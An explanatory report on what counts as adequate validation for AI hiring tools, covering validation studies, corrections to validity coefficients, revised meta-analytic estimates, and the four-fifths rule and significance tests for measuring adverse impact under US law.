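# What counts as adequate validation for AI used in employment decisions

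## What do AI hiring tools decide, and what would it mean to validate one?

AI hiring tools are programs that use a statistical or machine-learned model to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or employees. Employers apply them to résumés, recorded interviews, computer games and questionnaires, mostly to reduce a large pool of applicants to a number that recruiters can talk to. Validating such a tool means gathering evidence that its scores support the conclusions an employer draws from them.

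People disagree about what that evidence should be. Industrial psychologists, who study work and design tests for it, want to know whether a test relates to the job. The same question matters in US discrimination law, especially when a test screens out one group more than another. A newer kind of law, led by New York City's Local Law 144, requires statistics on how groups fare but no evidence about the job.

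### Where the tools sit between application and offer

An employer makes several decisions about an applicant before making an offer, and different tools handle different decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) breaks the process into steps. Software turns the employer's need into a list of requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates, filters the pool by fixed rules, ranks the people who remain and judges individuals against the criteria. An action follows, such as an invitation or a rejection, and much later an outcome, when the new employee does well or leaves. Early mistakes limit every later step. If the search never retrieves a qualified applicant, even a perfect ranking of the others will not include her.

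Résumé screeners and rankers work at the start of this chain. Older ones match keywords and fixed fields. Later ones learn from records of past applications, clicks, messages or hires, and the meaning of their scores depends heavily on which records the developer chose. A model trained on clicks, for example, predicts clicks. One ranker that Zhao and Wei review raised the rate at which clicks turned into further action by 17.29% in a live test. This is good evidence that the ranker helps a recruiting platform, but very little evidence that it can predict who will be good at a job. Training on past hires creates a different problem. Amazon built an experimental tool on a decade of its own résumé data, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) recounts the case, which ended with Amazon abandoning the project.

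Since about 2023, recruiters have also been able to use large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. A manager can paste in a résumé and a job description and ask for a rating from 1 to 100. This happens at the same stage as ordinary résumé screening, but often nobody has adapted the model to the task or checked it on the employer's own jobs. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, hypothesize that many smaller companies and government agencies use language models this way.

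Game-based and personality tests usually come early too, soon after the application. The applicant plays short computer games or fills in a questionnaire, and software converts choices and reaction times into estimates of mental ability or character. Webster mentions two commercial systems, Humantic AI and Crystal, that predict personality without a test, using material such as a résumé.

Scored interviews usually come in the middle of the hiring process. Applicants answer set questions by video or voice, either alone or with an automated interviewer, and a model scores their words and sometimes their voice or face. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which reports from AI interviews helped to choose the finalists, who then met a human interviewer. The pass rate in the human interview was about 20 percentage points higher for finalists chosen this way than for those chosen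 from résumés.

In most of these arrangements a person makes the final decision, and there is reason for that. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded establishes that a system can safely make the final hiring decision alone. But human review does little for an applicant ranked 400th when the recruiter reads only the first 50. US regulators defined selection procedures broadly enough to include such rankings long before anyone used AI to produce them. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal guidelines from 1978 on when and how employers should validate a test, define a selection procedure as any measure or procedure "used as a basis for any employment decision", including casual interviews and unscored application forms (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Both a résumé ranker and the later conversation with the hiring manager meet this definition.

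### How many employers use them

The most cautious figures come from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Some 39% of respondents worked in organisations that had adopted AI in human resources, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Typical uses were extracting data from résumés and scheduling interviews, so the 27% includes software that doesn't score candidates. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers, and it gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in the main text but 1,722 in the note on method.

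Companies that sell résumé help report much higher figures than SHRM does. In August 2025, Resume.org surveyed 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices, and 57% said their company used AI in hiring. Of those workers, 79% said their company used it to review résumés, 66% for candidate assessments and 34% for interviews, according to HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*. Resume.org's figure is probably higher than SHRM's partly because it also counted communicating with applicants and onboarding new staff.

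The surveys disagree most about how often software rejects applicants by itself, which is also what matters most here. A 2026 Resume Genius survey found that nearly 80% of hiring managers use AI in recruitment, but only 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review (CPA Practice Advisor, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). In another survey, 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person has reviewed them (WICPA, *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds*, 2026). The second survey covered 1,000 US human resources employees in March 2026 (methodology note, MyPerfectResume, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*).

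Wording may account for some of the difference. A manager who wrote a rule such as "reject anyone without a driving licence" may feel that a human made the decision, even though the rejection is automatic. Resume Genius offered a separate answer for AI that applies human-made rules, and 19% chose it. Both figures also count managers, so they don't measure the share of applicants affected. Castleman and colleagues say that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. AI seems to be common in US hiring, especially at large employers and at the résumé stage, but nobody has measured well how many applicants it rejects before a person reads their applications.

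### Two questions about one score

Suppose a call-centre company uses a model to score each applicant from 0 to 100, based on the application form, the résumé and the transcript of a short recorded interview. Recruiters invite everyone who scores 70 or more to a final interview and reject the rest. In one month 200 people apply, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and 40 of the 200 score 70 or more.

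One question about this model is whether people with higher scores do the job better. To find out, the company needs a criterion, meaning a measure of job success to compare with the scores. It could use supervisors' ratings after six months, the number of calls an agent resolves, or whether the agent is still there after a year. These measures can rank the same agent differently. An agent who hurries callers off the line may handle many calls per hour but get a poor rating from a supervisor who listens in. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion the employer draws from a score, for instance that an applicant who scores 80 will probably make a better agent than one who scores 50. Psychologists gather such evidence in several ways, the most familiar of which is correlating scores with a criterion. Because validity applies to the conclusion, the company could have good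 evidence that the score predicts success on the phones and none that it predicts who would make a good team leader.

The other question is whether groups fare differently. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a procedure passes or advances. A procedure has adverse impact when one group's selection rate is substantially lower than another's. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a rate below 80% of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact is a statistical finding and does not establish why the rates differ or whether the employer did wrong.

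A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other, as a lottery shows. Suppose the company switches off its model and draws 40 names at random. Suppose also that 100 of the 200 applicants would do the job well, 60 of them in group A and 40 in group B, perhaps because more people in group A have done phone work before.

| | Advanced from group A | Advanced from group B | Would do the job well, among the 40 advanced |
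|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, on average | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 |
| Scoring model | 28 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 34 |

The lottery has no expected adverse impact, since everyone has the same one-in-five chance. Even so, more than a third of such draws would split 23 to 17 or more unevenly between the groups, which is enough to breach the four-fifths rule by luck. The lottery also has no validity, because the people it picks are no better on average than the people it leaves out. The model picks far better agents, 34 good ones out of 40, but it has marked adverse impact, because group B's selection rate of 12% is less than half of group A's 28%.

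Personnel psychologists call the situation in the second row of the table the diversity–validity dilemma. Webster, who uses the term, also cites research by a hiring platform's staff in which models built to limit group differences came close to equal selection rates, so the dilemma may be less rigid than the older literature suggests. The numbers in the table are not enough to decide whether the company may use its model, because another test might predict as well with a smaller gap, and the measure of who "does the job well" might itself be biased against group B.

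A test of real chatbots found something close to the lottery. In 2025 Webster asked 13 versions of eight public AI platforms to rate résumés as an experienced recruiter would. In one part of the study, the résumés were identical except for names that suggested a candidate's race and sex. The fast version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, showed no detectable bias, and on two of the three résumés its average score for every group matched its score for the same résumé without a name. Another part included résumés that did not fit the job. For a job as a human resources manager, Grok gave 92 to a human resources résumé, 92 to that of a call-centre team manager from a bank and 89 to that of a senior finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three 83, 61 and 24. A system that gives nearly everyone the same high score will also give nearly every group the same high score, so Grok's lack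 of detectable bias means very little. The study shows that a real system can treat groups alike while barely separating suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, but it can't be used to estimate how commercial hiring products behave, because Webster tested free consumer chatbots on a handful of invented résumés and the models are now old.

Agreement with human recruiters is a common substitute for evidence of validity, but recruiters disagree with one another and have their own biases, as Zhao and Wei, and Castleman and colleagues, point out. The 20-point gain in *Better Together* is also based on human judgment. It shows that human interviewers liked the finalists more, which is useful to know but doesn't measure performance on the job.

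Castleman and colleagues test language models without relying on human judgments of which candidate is better. They write a résumé that meets a job's stated requirements, make a worse version by deleting some of the required qualifications or a better one by adding preferred ones, and check whether the model picks the stronger of the two. They call success at this "criterion validity". The term normally refers to a link between scores and job performance, but they assume that the qualifications in the advertisement matter for the work. They treat a high result as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A model that passes would still need to be checked against the call centre supervisors' ratings.

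Under US law, disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means that an employer treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral practice with adverse impact is unlawful because the job does not justify it, whatever the employer intended.

Disparate impact thus connects the two questions, because group statistics raise the issue and the employer's answer has to be about the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The agency has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines for review, according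 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already struck the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, after a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that they are unlawful, but it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related.

A bias audit examines less than a validation study does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit in general as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance, and those criteria could include accuracy, security or almost anything else. Under Local Law 144, the bias audit is a yearly calculation by an independent auditor, with a public summary, of how often a tool selects or highly scores members of each group and how those rates compare. For the call-centre company, the auditor would need the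 200 scores and the applicants' sex, race and ethnicity, but no information about how the people it hired did in the job.

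## How do psychologists show that a selection test is valid?

Industrial psychologists have worked for about a century on ways to find out whether people who score high on a selection test go on to do the job better. Their basic method is the validation study, which compares test scores with a criterion, such as a measure of job performance.

### A validation study from start to finish

To validate the 0 to 100 score that the call-centre company gives its applicants, a psychologist would begin with a job analysis. She would watch agents at work, talk to them and their supervisors, and list the agents' tasks. People who know the job would then rate each task for importance and frequency. If agents spend most of the day working out what callers want and almost none of it writing, the company has reason to measure listening and to stop marking applicants down for spelling.

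The company then chooses its criterion. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, which are noisy. Reliability is how consistent a person's scores are across repeated measurements or different raters. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an average reliability of 0.52 between supervisors rating the same employees, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It also cites other research that found averages of 0.60 for simple jobs and 0.48 for complex ones.

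The choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of two tests. Sackett and colleagues compare tests of cognitive ability, meaning reasoning and learning, with assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated job exercises. Separate reviews put the average correlation with performance at 0.51 for ability tests and 0.37 for assessment centres. But in studies that gave both to the same people and used the same performance measure, the correlations were 0.22 for ability tests and 0.44 for assessment centres. In the separate reviews, the studies of ability tests had looked almost entirely at how well people did their core tasks, while the studies of assessment centres had measured performance more broadly.

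With a criterion in place, the company needs people who have both a test score and a performance record. A concurrent study, the quicker method, tests current employees and compares their scores with performance ratings collected at about the same time. In a predictive study, the company tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance months later. Ideally, it hides the scores from hiring managers until then, so that some low scorers are hired too. Predictive studies are slow and expensive, and most employers run concurrent ones instead. In the reviews that Sackett and colleagues examined, concurrent studies made up 74% of the evidence in one review of interviews and 98% of the evidence on work samples, tests in which candidates do a piece of the job.

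Current employees differ from applicants in ways that could distort the results of a validation study. They have less reason to exaggerate their diligence on a personality questionnaire or to work hard at a difficult puzzle. What they have learned on the job may also have changed their scores. It is unclear how much these differences matter, because most of the literature doesn't report results separately for studies of employees and studies of applicants.

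The main result of either design is the validity coefficient, the correlation between scores and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that scores have no linear relationship with the criterion. Suppose the company tests 40 agents and finds a coefficient of 0.20. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.48, so the score could be useless or very good. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 350 agents.

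If the company used these same agents to design its scoring rule, it also needs to test the rule on a fresh sample, which psychologists call cross-validation. Any rule fitted to data reflects some chance patterns in that data. Suppose someone asks 101 employees 25 questions that have nothing to do with the job, then chooses the weights that best reproduce their performance ratings. The weighted score will typically correlate at about 0.5 with those employees' ratings, but at about zero with the ratings of other employees.

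Fitting a test's scoring to data can still improve its validity. Biodata questionnaires ask about a person's past experiences, and developers score them either by judgment or by weighting each answer by how strongly it correlated with performance in earlier data. Sackett and colleagues put the average validity of the data-driven versions in one review at 0.40, against 0.22 for those scored by judgment, and the advantage held in 18 studies that applied both methods to the same questions. Machine-learned hiring scores rely much more heavily on fitting to data, so testing them on a fresh sample is more important.

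### Three kinds of evidence, one argument

A correlation between test scores and job performance is criterion-related evidence. Psychologists used to speak of criterion-related, content and construct validity as if a test could have one without the others, and many practitioners still use these labels.

Content evidence concerns how well the tasks in a test match the work people do in the job. The call-centre company could build mock calls from the tasks rated most important in its job analysis, have applicants handle them, and ask experienced agents whether the calls fairly represent the work. It could make this argument for the test without computing a correlation. The argument is much harder to make for a puzzle game, because agents don't solve puzzles at work.

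A construct is the characteristic a test is meant to measure, such as patience. Construct evidence shows that the scores reflect it. If the company claims to measure patience, its scores should agree closely with other measures of patience and less closely with measures of vocabulary. Answers to questions meant to measure the same thing should also correlate, and applicants should answer them the way the designer assumed. A measure can fail by leaving out part of the construct, for example if it covers patience with slow callers but not with rude ones. It can also be affected by something unrelated to the construct. For example, a score taken from recorded interviews might rise with the quality of the applicant's microphone.

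*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the most authoritative American guidance on testing, now treats all of this as evidence for a single argument. The national associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) have published it together since 1966, most recently in 2014. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect because validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a test, not to the test itself. The chapter groups the evidence by source: the test's content, how people respond to it, its internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of using it.

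A single argument is needed because an employer's conclusion usually depends on several claims, and strong evidence for one does not support the others. The call-centre company assumes that a short interview shows how someone treats callers, that its software scores the answers consistently, that supervisors' ratings capture good service, and that high scorers get better ratings. A large correlation supports only the last assumption. If the software and the supervisors both give higher scores to people with a certain accent, scores and ratings could correlate strongly even if the scores don't identify good agents. The *Validity* chapter argues that a strong relation to a criterion is ordinarily not enough to justify an employment test.

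Under the *Standards*, unequal hiring rates between groups count against validity when the employer can trace them to a flaw in the measurement. The chapter gives the example of a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy. Such a test could correlate with performance and still not predict it comparably for all groups. Unequal rates alone do not make a conclusion invalid, since the groups may differ in a skill that the job requires.

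An employer needs evidence for each claim it relies on, but not every kind of evidence for every test. How much it needs depends on the stakes and on professional judgment. This is sensible, but it sets no fixed threshold, so a vendor and a critic can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. It is clearer who is responsible for what. Developers must provide evidence for the uses they intend, while users must judge whether that evidence applies in their own setting and provide their own if they use the scores for something else.

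A new edition of the *Standards* is in preparation. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the revision committee, which the three associations had chosen by June 2024. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a joint session on the foundations of the revised text and another at which AERA and NCME sought reactions to major changes in the chapters on applications, including workplace testing. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the 2014 edition already gave more attention to the workplace and to technology. But Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that some respondents wanted the revision to deal with AI and machine learning.

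The *Standards* apply to school exams and clinical questionnaires as well as job tests. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) has written a companion for hiring and promotion alone, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). This fifth edition follows the 2014 *Standards*, and the American Psychological Association (APA) has adopted it as an official statement. The *Principles* add practical advice for personnel psychologists on analysing work, choosing predictors and criteria, using studies from elsewhere and documenting the result. They are professional guidance, whereas the Uniform Guidelines were written for enforcing the law. The *Principles* also apply to software. SIOP's (2024) statement on AI-based assessments refers readers to them and lists five minimum criteria, including consistent scores on job-related characteristics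 and records that an auditor can check.

### Two corrections to the coefficient

Employers want to know how well test scores would predict real performance across everyone who applies. The coefficient in a validation study usually understates this, for two reasons that psychologists adjust for.

One is unreliability in the criterion. If supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60, only 60% of the variation in them reflects real differences between employees, and even a perfect predictor could correlate with them at no more than √0.60, or about 0.77. The correction divides by that ceiling:

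corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of the criterion)

Correcting for unreliability in the measure of job performance raises an observed correlation of 0.20 to 0.26, or to 0.28 if the measure's reliability is 0.52. Psychologists do not correct for the test's own unreliability, because the employer has to make decisions with the test as it is.

The other cause is range restriction. A company has performance ratings only for people it hired, and if it hired on the score, they will mostly be high scorers. The study then can't show how applicants who scored 30 would have done. Let U be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of hires' scores, the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread. When the company has selected directly on the score, the correction is:

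corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Suppose the observed coefficient is 0.20 and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as hires' scores. The numerator is 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.04 × 1.25), or about 1.025, so the corrected coefficient is about 0.29. The formula assumes that scores and performance are related by a straight line, with the same scatter around it at every score, including among low scorers who were not hired.

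Applying both corrections, reliability first, raises the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.37. The company has nearly doubled it without observing any more agents, so getting the reliability and the value of U right matters a great deal.

U is especially easy to get wrong in a concurrent study. Suppose an employer hired the top half of its applicants by interview score and now gives those employees a new test. The spread of interview scores among employees is 0.60 of the spread among applicants, so U for the interview is 1.67. The spread of test scores shrinks less, by an amount that depends on how strongly the test correlates with the interview. If the correlation is 0.50, the spread of test scores among employees is still √(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or about 0.92, of the spread among applicants. U for the test is then 1.09, which would raise a coefficient of 0.20 only to about 0.22.

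### What a coefficient buys

A coefficient of 0.30 is weak by the usual measure, since scores account for only 9% of the variation in performance. Employers care more about how many of their hires will succeed. In 1939 the psychologists Taylor and Russell published tables for estimating this from three numbers: the coefficient, the share of applicants able to succeed, and the share the employer hires.

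Suppose a company hires 40 of 200 applicants, half of whom could succeed in the job. Choosing at random would yield 20 successful hires on average. Choosing the top scorers on a test with a validity coefficient of 0.30 would yield about 27, or 67%. The imaginary scoring model that found 34 good agents among 40 would need a coefficient a little above 0.6, which is higher than the average that Sackett and colleagues report for any selection procedure.

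The gain depends heavily on the other two numbers. If the company has to hire half of its applicants, the same test raises the success rate only from 50% to 60%. If 90% of applicants could do the job anyway, hiring the top fifth raises the rate from 90% to about 96%. A modest test helps most when an employer can be choosy and many applicants would fail. The calculation also counts only the benefit to the employer. In the first example, 73 of the 100 people who could have done the job don't get it, although with 40 places even a perfect test would have turned away 60.

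### The estimates that fell

For more than two decades, the standard source for such coefficients was a 1998 article by Schmidt and Hunter, who summarised meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) for 19 selection procedures. They reported a coefficient of 0.51 for both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Sackett and colleagues re-examined the underlying meta-analyses and concluded that many of the corrections for range restriction had been much too large.

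| Procedure | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The validity estimate for cognitive ability tests depended heavily on one number, the U used to correct for range restriction. The estimate came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service tried out on many jobs over several decades. For jobs of medium complexity, the average observed coefficient was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with a U of 1.5 raised it to 0.51. But employers in these studies had not used the test scores to hire anyone, so U could be that high only if they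 had selected people on something that correlated at 0.80 or more with the test. Sackett and colleagues found no common pair of different selection procedures that correlated much above 0.50. Hunter got the 1.5 by pooling employees from many different jobs to stand in for the applicants to each one. In a later set of 264 similar studies, U was only 1.06.

Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the range correction for these studies, included jobs of every complexity and added two European meta-analyses. The weighted average was 0.31. In the hiring example, this lowers the expected share of hires who succeed from about 79% to 67%, compared with 50% under random choice.

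The validity estimate for structured interviews fell less, partly because a newer meta-analysis had found higher observed coefficients. That meta-analysis corrected its average from 0.36 to 0.70. For the concurrent studies, its correction assumed that employers had first kept the top half of candidates on an ability test and then hired the top tenth of those after an interview, or 5% of all applicants. Sackett and colleagues found no basis for that assumption. They corrected only the predictive studies for range restriction and combined the result with the older evidence to get 0.42.

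The revision was awkward for the field and for its authors, who admit they had used and taught the same corrections. In SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, Sackett calls it a "course correction". In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the reasons for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics also argued that the new figure for cognitive tests ignores job complexity, and that it is too early to give these tests a smaller role in hiring.

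The dispute over range restriction is mostly about how the employees in old studies were hired, which few of those studies recorded. If employers had already screened them with something close to the new test, a large correction is right. Sackett and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, and that uncorrected estimates tend to be slightly low. They also tried less cautious assumptions: a rating reliability of 0.52, earlier selection of the top 5%, and a correlation of 0.50 between the old procedure and the new test. The estimate for cognitive tests rose only to 0.36. The objection about complexity has some merit for demanding jobs, but it doesn't justify a return to 0.51, because that figure already came from jobs of medium complexity and still relies on the doubtful value of U. The old estimate looks clearly too high, although 0.31 may still be revised.

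In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss what the revised figures mean for employers. An employer could once defend a cognitive test that screened out more Black than white applicants by pointing to its large advantage in validity. On the revised figures, biodata and integrity tests predict about as well, with much smaller group differences. Structured interviews now have the highest average validity, but they take too much staff time to use with thousands of applicants. Automated scoring could change that, but the 2022 article includes a warning that researchers would have to check validity again under the new conditions.

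### When evidence carries over to another employer

Few employers have 350 people in one job to test, so most would like to rely on somebody else's study. Psychologists once thought that each employer needed a local study, because the same kind of test produced very different validity coefficients at different firms.

Much of that variation turned out to be noise. The earlier studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery averaged 75 people each. If the true coefficient were 0.30 everywhere, about one in twenty studies of that size would still produce a coefficient below 0.08 or above 0.49 by chance. Differences in the reliability of ratings and the range of scores add more variation. Validity generalization means pooling past studies, removing the variation that such causes explain, and using what is left to estimate validity in a new setting. If little variation is left, the average coefficient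 is a good guide and may well be better than a small local study.

The *Validity* chapter sets three conditions for relying on earlier studies. There should be many of them, they should represent the kind of situation the employer is in, and their results should show a clear and consistent pattern after statistical corrections. These corrections affect both the average result and how consistent the results appear. A local study is more useful the more the employer's situation differs from those already studied, whether in the job, the criterion, the people tested, how the test measures its construct, or the date.

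The validity of structured interviews still varies a good deal between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that true validity has an average of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.19, which implies that one employer in ten would get less than about 0.18. Data-driven biodata has a lower average, 0.38, but higher validity at this low end, so a cautious employer might prefer it.

An employer can also rely on a single good study from another employer if a job analysis shows that the two jobs involve essentially the same work. A call centre that answers billing questions for an electricity company could probably use a study of agents who do the same for a gas company, provided it uses the same test and scores it the same way. It would have a much weaker case for using a study of telephone sales staff, even if both employers call their workers agents.

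## How is adverse impact measured?

A validation study can show that scores predict performance without showing how different groups fare. To measure that, an employer compares the share of each group's applicants who advance. People disagree about how large a gap has to be before it matters, and about which applicants and decisions to count.

### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which the federal agencies wrote to clarify the Uniform Guidelines, sets out the calculation behind the four-fifths rule. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 usually indicates adverse impact. If an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants, the selection rates are 60% and 30%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.50.

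When there are several groups, the agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate. In another of their examples, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three groups have impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian ratio indicates adverse impact, because it is the only one below four-fifths; the Hispanic ratio is exactly four-fifths.

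Four federal bodies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Guidelines. They called it a "rule of thumb" for "keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies", and said that it was not a legal definition. A low ratio gives an agency a reason to ask for more information, but other evidence may still show discrimination when the ratio is high. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) covers how the law's existing requirements may apply to adverse impact in AI hiring tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EEOC calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

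The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unlawful in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but described them as "still in effect today" and did not discuss the four-fifths rule. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued the final rule when National Law Review (2026) described the plan. Employers will still calculate impact ratios because New York City's law requires them.

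One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. The agencies give the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be ruled out. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and the difference matters in practice.

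When very few people pass, a small gap in selection rates can produce a low ratio. If a résumé ranker advances 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio is 0.75, although the gap is only five people in every thousand.

### How much of the gap is luck?

Even a procedure that treats two groups alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each. Significance tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The most common is the z test, which divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

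z = (rate 1 − rate 2) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The gap is 0.10, p is 0.45, and the denominator is about 0.070, so z is about 1.4, which means the gap is about 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

By convention, a gap of more than about two standard deviations is statistically significant. If the groups had equal prospects, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. According to DCI Consulting, the office that polices federal contractors endorsed this threshold and relied mainly on z tests in the vast majority of its settlements. The consultancy also describes a significant result as having a 95% probability of not being due to chance. This is a common misreading, because the 5% figure is calculated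 by assuming that chance is the only cause, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true.

The z test is an approximation that works poorly with small numbers. Fisher's exact test avoids the problem by counting the possible outcomes. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and the employer selects five men and three women. There are 125,970 ways to pick eight people out of 20, and 35% of them contain four men and four women. Every other split is at least as uneven as five to three, so a random draw would produce a gap at least this large 65% of the time.

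| Selected | Impact ratio | z | Fisher's test: how often chance gives such a gap | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 men, 40 of 100 women | 0.80 | 1.4 | 20% | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 500 of 1,000 men, 400 of 1,000 women | 0.80 | 4.5 | less than 0.01% | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 5 of 10 men, 3 of 10 women | 0.60 | 0.9 | 65% | 0.19 to 1.86 |

Used alone, the four-fifths rule flags only the employer with 20 applicants, where the evidence is weakest. It doesn't flag the employer with 2,000 applicants because the ratio is exactly 0.80, even though that gap is almost certainly not due to chance. If the employer with 200 applicants had selected one fewer woman, its ratio would have fallen to 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it.

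The ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied, while the z score depends on both the number of applicants and the size of the gap. If a tool passes 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, z is about 2.2, which is statistically significant, but the ratio is 0.99. A confidence interval for the ratio is more useful than either number because it shows the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it.

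The four-fifths rule raises more false alarms when the selection rate is low. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups with equal prospects. If everyone has a 50% chance of selection, the lower group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the higher group's by chance about one time in ten. If everyone has a 10% chance, this will happen more than half the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculates error rates for a range of passing rates. It concludes that the rule misses many real cases of adverse impact and wrongly flags fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time.

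Small samples are a problem for significance tests too. If men have a 50% chance of selection and women 30%, a z test on 50 applicants of each sex will miss the difference nearly half the time. The agencies gave this as their reason for relying mainly on the ratio.

The tests can also give conflicting results. If an employer selects 9 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, z is 2.07, just past the threshold, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 8%, which is not significant. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that courts regard both kinds of test as reliable and have to choose between them based on the facts of the case.

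The Guidelines allow for both measures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. When numbers are small, the EEOC and its partner agencies also won't normally assume adverse impact if a single hiring decision could reverse the result, unless the pattern continues over time. For example, if an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have made the Black selection rate higher.

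### Who counts as an applicant, and at which stage

A selection rate depends on who counts as an applicant, and employers have some freedom in deciding that. The agencies define an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered, and they leave out people who withdraw voluntarily. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the call-centre company, and 30 of the women give up when they learn that they must record a video interview. Fifty of the men pass, and so do 35 of the 70 remaining women. If the company leaves out the women who withdrew, both selection rates are 50% and the ratio is 1. If it counts everyone who started, the women's rate is 35% and the ratio is 0.70. The agencies say that an employer may have to justify a standard that disproportionately discourages one group, but the company wouldn't notice the effect of the video interview from its usual calculation.

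Recruiting more widely can lower the ratio. Suppose the company advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90. It then advertises to women with no telephone experience, and 50 more women apply, of whom five advance. The company now advances as many women as men, but the women's rate has fallen to 33% and the ratio to 0.67. The Guidelines make an exception when special recruiting makes the applicant pool atypical. An employer that advertised only where men would see it could have a high ratio, because the women it didn't reach aren't counted.

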